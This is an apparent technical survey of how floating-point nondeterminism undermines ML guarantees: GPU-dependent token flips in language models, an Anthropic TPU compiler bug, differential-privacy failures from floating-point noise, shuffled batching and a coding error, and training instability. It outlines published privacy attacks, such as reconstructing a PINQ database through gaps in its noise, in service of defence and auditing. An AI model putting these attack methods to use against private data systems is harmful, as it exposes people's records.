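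The same model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition test, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve setups. The test has only 30 problems, so that is a difference of fewer than three problems. On the larger set, the standard deviation was about 1 point, so average accuracy is fairly stable even when most individual answers change. A guarantee about a model's average score can still hold on a different machine, but a claim that it gives a particular answer to a particular prompt may not.

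Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three types of Nvidia GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, answers under greedy decoding differed between at least two of them for 31 to 100 per cent of problems. They also found differences that anyone repeating such tests could mistake for hardware effects. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, and for that reason runs from different days differed in up to 37.6 per cent of cases.

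Two measured quantities explain most of these rates. One is the margin, the gap between the two highest scores. A gap of 0.1 means that the leading token is about 1.1 times as likely as the next. The other is the shift Δ that a change of GPU causes in this gap. A token flips when the shift is larger than the margin and goes in the wrong direction. Among small margins, the proportion of steps with a margin below x is about ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Since only half of the shifts go in the wrong direction, the chance of a flip at one step is roughly

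p = ½ρ|Δ|,

and the chance that an answer of L tokens changes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

In bfloat16 the median shift was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, this makes p about 0.3 per cent, so a 500-token answer has a 79 per cent chance of changing. Calculating in float32 reduced the median shift between two of the GPUs to 0.000018, which lowers that chance to about 0.05 per cent. The full calculation by Cooper and colleagues, which uses the whole range of shifts, gave rates typically 1.5 times the measured ones. Ten times more precision gives ten times fewer flips, but only results that are identical bit for bit guarantee that there are none.

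Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested a model with half a billion weights. In float16, moving from single requests to batches of 32 flipped 62 of 32,640 choices, or 0.19 per cent. All 62 had a margin below 0.05. Rerunning the single requests flipped none, so batching caused the changes. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 16 changed 54 per cent of the margins, but batches of 32 changed none. With 512 tokens, none changed at any batch size tested. A reported flip rate therefore means little without the text length and batch size. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports similar variation in token probabilities on three types of Nvidia GPU and on a Huawei chip.

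### Ten thousand trials without a flip

*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result. Each of 10,000 trials multiplied random numbers to produce 1,024 scores, once alone and once in a batch of 16. The highest score never changed between the two, in either bfloat16 or float16. If the differences were independent Gaussian noise, it should have changed in 1.36 per cent of bfloat16 trials, or about 136 times, and in 0.17 per cent of float16 trials.

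Yashwanth concludes that the errors are correlated, so the scores tend to move together and keep their ranking, but the reported figures don't demonstrate correlation. They come from the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of errors varies together and should be zero off its diagonal if the errors are independent. Off-diagonal entries made up 9 per cent of the total in bfloat16 and 47 per cent in float16. With 10,000 trials, however, chance makes every estimated entry slightly different from zero, and the calculation adds up the absolute values of about a million of them, so independent Gaussian errors would give about 89 per cent. A simpler explanation may be that most scores came out identical in both calculations and a few differed by a whole rounding step, a pattern that a Gaussian curve describes badly.

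The experiment is still evidence against a common noise model, but it doesn't contradict the results for language models. It tested a single multiplication, whereas errors in a language model pass through dozens of layers. Zero flips in 10,000 trials is also compatible with a true flip rate as high as 0.03 per cent, and at that rate about a quarter of 1,000-token answers would change.

### A production failure at Anthropic

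The compiler bug that affected Claude in August 2025 began with a mismatch in precision. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting that should always select it. The models calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler could convert some operations to float32 for speed. Probabilities of 0.3001 and 0.3004, for example, differ in float32 but round to the same number in bfloat16. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable gave different results, and the token disappeared from the list of candidates.

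Anthropic's engineers first added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug. This bug made a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the search, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In September the company withdrew the August change, switched to an exact search and moved some further operations to float32. It published no figure for the share of requests the bug affected. The 16 per cent figure in its postmortem is the peak for an unrelated routing error.

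The precision mismatch and the search bug would invalidate a proof in different ways. The compiler converted to float32 by default, as documented, so a proof that assumed bfloat16 throughout would have been wrong even on a machine working as designed. The faulty search was a bug in the trusted base, and even a proof that modelled both precisions correctly would not have covered it.

### Repairs, by cost and coverage

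The simplest fix is to compute with more precision. Using float32 throughout takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. LayerCast, from Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer to float32 just before use. With either method, each chip still adds numbers in its own order, so flips become rare but remain possible.

Batch-invariant kernels instead fix the order of addition, so a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab released such kernels in 2025, and the serving program SGLang adopted them. The kernels replace routines that contain long sums, including matrix multiplication and attention. ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, makes the order depend only on the shape of the problem, whatever the type of GPU. It calculates in float32 and avoids tensor cores, the fast matrix units on Nvidia GPUs, because their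 internal rounding is undocumented and differs between generations.

Other systems keep the fast kernels and check the results. *LLM-42* (2026) recalculates tokens in a fixed way and discards any that disagree, but only for requests that need it. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only the steps where the top scores are close.

| Repair | What it covers | Reported cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
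| Float32 throughout | Batch size and GPU type, nearly always | Twice the memory and time | 2.2% of answers differed in one test |
| LayerCast | Batch size and GPU type, nearly always | 34% less memory than float32 | Up to 3.4% of answers differed |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Batch size, on one type of GPU | Matrix multiplication about 20% slower | Changes of GPU type |
| ReproFuse | Batches up to 64, three types of GPU | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast | Attention; one problem differed in one of 12 tests |
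| *LLM-42* | Chosen requests, on one type of GPU | Within 3% of full speed if one request in 11 needs it | Changes of GPU type |
| *MarginGate* | Batch size, with greedy decoding | Rechecks 15 to 19% of steps | Random sampling and other decoding methods |

The 20 per cent figure understates the slowdown in a complete system, since SGLang's deterministic mode ran at less than half the normal speed in the *LLM-42* test. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to avoid this slowdown by training a model to prefer larger margins. The share of answers that changed with batch size fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips occurred at the same margins as before, so this training makes flips rarer but does not rule them out.

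None of these methods shows that an answer is right. A deterministic program can make the same mistake every time, and a network altered to fail on a particular setup would fail there reliably. But determinism reduces the set r(x; θ, E) to a single output, which makes it possible to verify the network in one fixed environment. The first result of Szász and colleagues shows that interval bounds are then sound if the verifier exactly copies the machine's order of operations, precision and rounding.

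This adds no overhead when the network runs, but someone has to know those details and keep them fixed. On tensor cores they are undocumented. Many programs also choose kernels by timing the candidates on the local machine. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on three types of GPU, it chose the same settings for only three of nine matrix shapes, and repeating it on one GPU changed its choice for one shape. A new batch size or a software update could therefore void the certificate without anyone noticing. This is manageable for a small network in a sealed device, but hardly realistic for a service that runs on several kinds of chip.

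Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order. It stores every number as a whole number of equal steps, such as hundredths. Adding whole numbers is exact unless the total becomes too large, so 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 is 16,777,218 in any order. Rounding still occurs when the machine shortens a product to fit the format, but the error is at most half a step if the machine rounds to the nearest step. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practically sound verification, although they did not test it. The main drawback is the limited range. With steps of 1/65,536, a 32-bit number can only reach about 32,768, so engineers have to rescale the network, measure its accuracy again and prove that no sum overflows. Jia and Rinard's proposal of fixed step sizes uses the same idea.

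A more modest approach is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol for checking someone else's neural-network calculation. The protocol accepts a result if the output of each operation lies within a calculated or measured error range, and traces any dispute to a single operation. It works with ordinary kernels at normal speed and across different makes of chip. But it only establishes that the calculation was accurate enough, and two results that both pass can still lead to different tokens when the top scores are nearly equal.

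## Privacy guarantees that depend on perfect random noise

The small numerical differences that a protocol like TAO accepts are harmless when only accuracy matters, but they can do harm when the numbers come from personal data, because the last bits of a number may reveal whose records went into it. The standard protection against such leaks is differential privacy, the precise version of the privacy guarantee outlined at the start. It applies to any randomized procedure, from a single noisy count to a whole training run.

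Call the procedure M, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.21, e^ε is about 1.23, so a result with a 10 per cent chance without someone's record has at most a 12.3 per cent chance with it, plus δ. The δ term, often 10⁻⁵, allows for rare failures. If S contains only outputs that D′ can never produce, the right-hand side is just δ, so the total probability that D produces them is at most δ. Anyone who sees such an output knows that the data set was not D′.

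### One private update

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) lists Google and Meta among its users. Each update has three steps:

1. Form a batch by including each training example independently with a small probability q. This is called Poisson subsampling.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch and clip it, that is, multiply it by min(1, C/‖g‖), so that its length is at most C.
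3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divide by the expected batch size and take a step.

With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and is clipped to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) is short enough to stay as it is. Their sum is (0.9, 1.2). Removing the first example moves the sum to (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 1. Because of clipping, adding or removing one example never moves the sum by more than C. This maximum change is the sensitivity, and the noise must be large enough to hide it. For a single release with ε below 1, a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε times the sensitivity is enough. That is about 9.7 times the sensitivity for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

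Training can use much less noise because the batches are random. If an example has a 1 per cent chance of being in a batch, an observer cannot tell whether it took part, and a step with ε = 1 counts as a step with ε of about 0.017. Accounting software combines the privacy losses from all the steps. The total also applies to the finished model, because training computes the model from the noisy sums alone.

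### Gaps between the possible outputs

The proof assumes noise from an exact continuous distribution, which no computer can produce. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that this mismatch can break the guarantee. The attack was on Laplace noise, which is commonly used for database queries and has a privacy theorem with δ = 0. To generate this noise, programs typically draw a uniform random number U between 0 and 1, compute λ ln U, where λ is the sensitivity divided by ε, and choose a random sign.

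Imagine a crude machine that can only draw U from 1/8, 2/8, …, 8/8 and keeps two decimals. With λ = 1, the noise is one of

0, ±0.13, ±0.29, ±0.47, ±0.69, ±0.98, ±1.39, ±2.08.

If the true count is 0, the possible outputs between 0 and 1 are 0, 0.13, 0.29, 0.47, 0.69 and 0.98. If the true count is 1, they are 0.02, 0.31, 0.53, 0.71, 0.87 and 1. The two lists have no number in common, so 0.69 can only come from a count of 0 and 0.71 only from a count of 1. With exact Laplace noise, either count could produce either output.

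Float64 has far more values, and some outputs are possible for both a count of 0 and a count of 1. But with λ = 3, Mironov found two outputs near 1.5, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, one possible only for a count of 0 and the other only for 1. For every λ tested up to 3, a single output ruled out one of the two counts at least 35 per cent of the time.

Adding more noise does not fix the problem. With λ = 1,000,000 and counts of 100 and 101, ε is 10⁻⁶, so an answer should reveal almost nothing, but nearly 40 per cent of answers ruled out one of the counts. Mironov used this flaw to attack PINQ, a system for private database queries, by querying how many records began with each possible character, repeating the query until only one count remained possible, and then moving on to the next character. The attack recovered a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total ε below 10⁻⁶.

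Gaussian noise is harder to attack, because common methods combine two uniform random numbers to make two noise values. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, found a way. In one of these methods, the uniform numbers are multiples of 1/R for some large whole number R. It follows that two noise values s₁ and s₂, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, must make

R² · exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

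a whole number. The attacker subtracts each candidate answer from the outputs and checks which remainders pass this test, trying neighbouring numbers as well to allow for rounding. Similar tests worked on private counts with noise from NumPy, PyTorch and the Go language. Against Go, the attack reached a verdict at least 76 per cent of the time, and at least 99 per cent of its verdicts were right.

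Jin and colleagues also attacked DP-SGD in Opacus, Meta's library for private training in PyTorch. The attacker knew two possible batches of 64 handwritten digits, saw the noisy gradient and had to say which batch it came from. When one batch contained a single 0 among images of another digit, the attacker was right up to 92.56 per cent of the time. The success rate rose as more noise was added, whereas with exact Gaussian noise it would have fallen towards 50 per cent. When the extra image resembled the rest of the batch, the attacker did no better than chance.

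The guarantee is supposed to hold for every pair of batches, so this refutes it. However, the attacker needs the noisy gradients, which a central server sees when several clients train a model together. Someone with only the finished model sees the combined effect of many updates, so the experiment is much weaker evidence of a risk in that case.

### Noise on a grid

One tempting fix is to round the noise before adding it. But if the noise is always a multiple of 0.01 and the two possible answers are 3 and 3.005, the third decimal identifies the answer. Mironov's snapping mechanism rounds after the addition instead. It limits the exact answer to the range from −B to B, adds Laplace noise, rounds the result to a multiple of Λ (the smallest power of two that is at least λ), and applies the limits again. Every data set now has the same possible outputs. For a query with sensitivity 1, Mironov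 proved that

ε ≤ 1/λ + 2⁻⁴⁹ · B/λ.

With λ = 10 and B = 1,000, rounding adds less than 2 × 10⁻¹³ to the ideal ε of 0.1. The answers are less accurate, however, because they now come in steps of 16.

This proof requires a correctly rounded logarithm and a generator that can return every float64 number between 0 and 1 with the right probabilities, which many standard generators cannot do. It also takes the sensitivity as given, but rounding can increase it. Mironov's example adds 2³⁰ and then 2³⁰ copies of −2⁻²³ in float64, from left to right, and gets the correct result, 2³⁰ − 128. If the first number is 1 larger, every subtraction is lost to rounding and the result is 2³⁰ + 1, so changing one person's value by 1 changes the sum by 129. DP-SGD also adds many clipped values in floating point, so a complete proof would have to bound this effect.

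Discrete noise avoids continuous distributions. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) studies noise that takes only whole-number values, with probabilities proportional to exp(−n²/2σ²). The program first rounds the gradients to a grid and then adds noise in whole grid steps. In tests by Jin and colleagues on handwritten digits, a grid spacing of 0.001 gave the same accuracy as ordinary Gaussian noise. Their model had 26,010 weights, so rounding a clipped gradient to that grid could lengthen it by up to 0.08, or 8 per cent of the clipping limit, and the noise has to cover this extra length too.

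Discrete noise can also leak information through the time taken to generate it. Jin and colleagues found that two public implementations took longer to produce larger noise values. They reported that a timing attack on a private sum identified the data set 69.15 per cent of the time at ε = 1, rising to 99.65 per cent at ε = 10. An attacker who ignored the timing and chose the data set with the nearer sum would be right with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), which is 69.7 and 99.7 per cent, so these figures do not establish a leak. The measured link between time and noise is better evidence. Generating the noise in advance or making every draw take equally long removes this link. Timing also matters less in DP-SGD, where an observer sees only the total time for many draws.

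Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of addition, but the privacy guarantee also requires the noise to take each value on the fixed-point grid with the right probability. Mironov considered fixed-point algorithms immune to the original attack, but *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) analyses weaknesses in fixed-point versions of continuous noise. It also cites an audit by Chourasia and colleagues that found several vulnerabilities of this general kind in Apple's differential privacy framework.

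Privacy proofs also assume perfectly random bits, but programs use generators that expand a short seed, and an attacker can predict the output of some of them. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) combines discrete outputs with cryptographically secure randomness and reports that this fix makes DP-SGD only 3 to 7 per cent slower. The guarantee still depends on the generator, the code and the chip.

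### Shuffled data and independent draws

A program with perfect noise can still give less privacy than claimed if it forms batches differently from how the proof assumes. Most training software shuffles the data, cuts it into batches of equal size and processes them in turn, so each example appears once per pass. Under Poisson subsampling, an example may appear several times or not at all, and the batch size varies. Shuffling is faster because it doesn't need random access to a data set that may not fit in memory. It also keeps the batch size fixed, which suits the chips. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced DP-SGD for deep learning in 2016, wrote that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis".

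Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, proved that replacing Poisson subsampling with shuffling can greatly weaken the privacy guarantee. With 10,000 steps, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Poisson subsampling gives an ε below 1.96 (e^ε ≈ 7), while shuffling gives an ε above 10.99 (e^ε ≈ 59,000). Shuffling was hardly better than leaving the data in a fixed order.

Other people's records cause the problem. Suppose that batches have 100 examples, that all the other examples contribute −1 each to the sum, and that the attacker wants to know whether one particular record contributes +1 or is blank and contributes 0. After shuffling, every batch without that record totals −100 before noise. The batch with it totals −98 or −99, which shows the attacker which batch to examine. Under Poisson subsampling, whether one record is in a batch doesn't affect which others are,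 so the total of the others doesn't reveal which batch contains it.

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap with a privacy audit, an attack that gives a lower bound on the true ε. It used 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image and language models. In about two-thirds of them, ε under shuffling was substantially higher than the value for Poisson subsampling. The table combines these results with those of Chua and colleagues.

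| Setting | ε if draws are independent | Lower limit on ε with shuffling | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps, σ = 0.5 | below 1.96 | 10.99 | Proof |
| 10,000 steps, σ = 1.3 | below 0.031 | 0.26 | Proof |
| 100 steps, σ = 1.0 | 0.73 | 4.01 | Audit of simplified training |
| Image model, CIFAR-10 | 6.24 | 6.39 | Audit of simplified training |
| Image model, Places-365 | 7.53 | 13.54 | Audit of simplified training |
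| Language model, MNLI | 3.00 | 12.73 | Audit of simplified training |
| Small network, Fashion MNIST, batches of 100 | 1.0 | 3.46 | Audit of trained models |
| Small network, Fashion MNIST, batches of 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.96 | Audit of trained models |

The audits of simplified training used the published settings but not the published models, and the attacker chose every example's gradient, which would ruin a real model. In the last two rows, the attacker could insert only the target's gradient and one more in each batch. When the attacker could insert the target's gradient but no other, the measured ε stayed below the claimed value in every setting. The results still refute the claimed guarantees, because those are supposed to hold against the strongest attacker. They do not show that an ordinary attacker could extract anyone's data from the published models.

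Small programming choices can widen the gap. Some code divides the data into batches and then shuffles the batches, so the same examples always stay together. For a claimed ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured 1.00 with this mistake and 0.09 with proper shuffling. In public code files for non-private training, they found the wrong order in about 290 files and the right order in about 10,800.

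The direct fix is to sample batches the way the proof assumes. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) made this practical for large data sets. Its program draws Poisson batches in parallel across many machines, fills small batches with dummy examples of zero weight and trims any batch that exceeds a maximum size. A modified proof accounts for the trimming. At the same noise level, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained with shuffling. At small ε, Poisson subsampling gave better models once the accounting for shuffling was corrected, even though the corrected accounting still favoured shuffling.

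Another option is random allocation, also called balls-in-bins sampling, which independently assigns each example to k randomly chosen steps out of t. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) calls it the leading candidate to replace Poisson subsampling. Its batch sizes vary little, and exact accounting is possible, whereas tight accounting for shuffling is still an open problem. Matching each example's chance of being in each batch isn't enough, because in the same paper a scheme with the same chances but positively dependent draws exceeded the Poisson bound by a factor of 3.4 with only four steps.

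*Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) and *DP-λCGD* (2026) both criticize the still common practice of shuffling data while reporting privacy guarantees that assume Poisson sampling. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), many large-scale implementations use shuffling for efficiency. This mismatch is now hard to defend because a correct method loses almost no accuracy.

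### A guarantee refuted by training 200,000 models

Plain coding errors can do more damage than rounding or shuffling. In 2022, Stevens and colleagues published a private training method called backpropagation clipping, along with its code. It reached 98.9 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 30 times better than the state of the art. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) tested the claim.

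They took one test image, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in a corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same digits plus this image. For each model, they guessed that the image had been in the training data if the model's loss on it was below 2.64. They had chosen the image and the threshold using separate models, which they discarded so that the choice could not bias the result.

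Differential privacy limits how well any such guess can work. If TPR is the share of models trained with the image that the test identifies, and FPR is the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε.

The test flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of the others, a ratio of about 28. A guarantee of ε = 0.21 allows a ratio of at most about 1.23. To allow for chance, Tramèr and colleagues used a lower bound of 4.491 per cent for the first rate and an upper bound of 0.274 per cent for the second. These bounds still give a ratio of 16.4, so ε must be above 2.79, with a probability of error below 10⁻¹⁰. They say 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics chip, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 per cent confidence.

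The cause was that the code added noise that was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The code averaged the loss over the batch, which divided each example's training signal by 4,096 before clipping. After clipping, one example could still contribute up to the full limit, but the noise was set as if it could contribute only 1/4,096 of that. The developers accepted the finding and increased the noise, which made the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar mistakes.

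A check that needs much less computation would have caught this error. If one example can change the batch gradient by at most s, then a batch of B examples cannot have a gradient longer than B·s. The original code violated this limit. The check takes only a few lines of code and no extra training, though passing it proves little.

Similarly, a successful attack in an audit refutes a guarantee, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak, as with the attacker who could insert a single gradient into shuffled training. Each attack also tests for one kind of leak, so a test based on a model's loss, for example, is unlikely to detect gaps in the last bits of the noise.

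Another limit is that training thousands of copies of a large model takes too much compute. Newer audits therefore insert many test examples into one training run and guess which ones the program used. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that such audits seem to fall short of the true ε for some algorithms, and Annamalai and colleagues avoided them for this reason. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) instead proposes a check during software development. It argues that tests based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on pipelines with many parts, so its auditor also uses some knowledge of the program's internals.

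## The same training recipe, run twice

A differential privacy guarantee covers every model that a training procedure could produce, which is why Tramèr and colleagues trained 200,000 models to refute one such guarantee. A robustness certificate, by contrast, covers a single finished network, and developers often retrain to add data or correct a mistake. The old certificate is of little use if the new network behaves differently.

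### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much networks from the same recipe differ. They trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Four things could vary between runs: the random starting weights, the order of the data, random changes to the images such as crops and flips, and the output of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines. The faster cuDNN routines can give slightly different results each time. For each source of variation, they trained 100 networks in which only that source varied.

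The networks reached an accuracy of about 90 per cent. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for image changes and 0.22 for cuDNN. If these effects were independent and additive, varying all four together would give about 0.47. The measured value was 0.26, so any one source had nearly the same effect as all four together.

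Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change with this effect. They fixed every source of variation and moved one randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next float32 number up or down. In one case, the weight went from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training data, the original and altered networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, one was at 41.27 per cent and the other at 30.85. Both finished at about 90 per cent. Among 100 networks with different one-bit changes, pairs disagreed on an average of 10.6 per cent of the test images, compared with 10.7 per cent when all four sources varied.

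Other networks and data sets gave similar results. The figures below come from 100 runs each, or 20 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Disagreement is the average share of test images on which two networks give different answers.

| Data and network | Accuracy SD, one bit (points) | Accuracy SD, all sources (points) | Disagreement, one bit (%) | Disagreement, all sources (%) |
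|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| MNIST digits, small network | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The handwritten digits are a partial exception, since changing one bit caused only about half as much disagreement as varying everything. A small language model followed the general pattern, with disagreement on 17.7 per cent of its predictions after one-bit changes and 17.4 per cent when everything varied.

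A developer can make training repeatable by fixing all the seeds and switching cuDNN to deterministic routines, though this makes training about 15 per cent slower. The same program on the same machine then produces the same network every time. But adding one photograph to the training set or moving to another type of GPU will change some weight by at least one bit, and the resulting network will probably differ from the original about as much as one trained from a new seed.

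### Why small differences grow

Suppose two runs use the same batches in the same order, and their weights differ by a small vector δ. One step of gradient descent turns this difference into approximately

δₖ₊₁ = (I − ηH) δₖ,

where I is the identity matrix, η the step size and H the Hessian. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. The difference shrinks if h lies between 0 and 2/η. It grows if h is negative or greater than 2/η, and both happen in ordinary training.

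The loss J(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 has two minima, at −1 and 1, and a local maximum at 0, where the curvature is −1. With a step size of 0.1, each step near 0 multiplies θ by about 1.1. Two runs that start at 10⁻⁹ and −10⁻⁹ are close together after 100 steps, but after about 190 steps they are near 0.1 and −0.1, and they finish at opposite minima.

The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier has no negative curvature. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the one-bit experiment on linear models, the weights stayed close throughout training and the finished models' predictions matched on every test image. When they added a single hidden layer, the standard deviation of accuracy was as high as 0.28 points.

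*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) investigated when in training a network is most sensitive to small changes. The researchers trained an image network, ResNet-20, up to some point, copied it, changed the copy slightly and finished training both with identical batches and image augmentations. They then measured how much the training loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise, or high barrier, means the two runs ended in separate valleys of the loss.

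Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training. In the second half of training, a change had to be about 10 per cent of the size of the starting weights to produce any barrier. The barriers remained when Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match the other, so the networks probably compute different functions, rather than the same function with their units in a different order.

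Neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially during training. The formula above predicts exponential growth while the curvature stays constant, so it explains why differences can grow but not how fast they grow in a real network. Kwok and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

Summers and Dinneen kept the first 50 of 500 passes identical and let the random choices differ afterwards, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as before. This seems to contradict the finding that only the very beginning of training is so sensitive. But their runs received different batches at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and then kept everything the same. Networks with no barrier between them can also give different answers on individual images.

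Using wider, shallower networks and increasing the step size more slowly at the start made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the initial sensitivity. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable in further training, but more pre-training did not always help. On two language tasks, versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, were least stable after the full two million steps of pre-training. A wrong number from a faulty chip is another such disturbance, and it is likely to matter more the earlier it occurs.

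### Average accuracy barely changes

Networks trained the same way can differ widely in test accuracy even if none is really better than the others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their high scores were almost entirely luck.

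The reason is that errors on different images are almost independent. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2 per cent of the networks and another by 60.7 per cent. If these results were independent, 21.97 per cent of networks would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, independent errors on n images would give the test accuracy a standard deviation of

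√(ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)) / n,

which is 0.145 points here. The measured value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

Networks can disagree often and still score almost the same. Suppose every run gives the same answers on 9,000 images and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 1,000. Two runs then differ on about 500 images, or 5 per cent, but the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of only √(1,000/4), or about 16 images (0.16 percentage points). Both figures are close to those Jordan measured in fully trained networks.

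For two-class tasks, Jordan also derived the spread without repeated training. The derivation uses an observed property called calibration: among images that a share q of runs label positive, about a share q really are positive. A run then misclassifies such an image with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance of its answer is q(1 − q), half as much. The variance of the accuracy over n test images is therefore about the error rate divided by 2n. With a 10 per cent error rate and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.22 points. The formula's results matched the measured values very closely on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10.

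Jordan's result supports a guarantee about average accuracy, provided that the new images resemble the training images and training is stable. Training is not always stable. When Jordan trained BERT further on a small set of sentence pairs, the estimated true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the standard version and 2.08 for the large one, so choosing the best of several large models would bring a real improvement. On CIFAR-10, doubling the step size from its best value raised the measured standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points but increased the estimated true variance fivefold. The result also can't support a robustness certificate, because it doesn't establish stability on single inputs.

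### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied what happens when the inputs change. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Developers can't tell these models apart by test score, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one they get.

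With underspecification, one training run may learn a shortcut that another run avoids. This differs from the better-known problem of misleading data, where every run would probably learn the same shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a network trained on photographs of these lesions can score well by relying on the ink.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds and tested them on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on another image collection. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

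| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Chance errors of the kind Jordan describes can't explain the larger figures. On 50,000 pixelated images with an average accuracy of 19.7 per cent, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, far below the measured 2.4. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones.

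The medical examples are more relevant to practice, but the evidence is weaker. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, although only 287 images came from that type of camera. Ten networks for skin conditions also seemed to vary more on some skin types than overall. Chance could easily account for the variation on three of the four types examined, and the p-value for the fourth was 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests.

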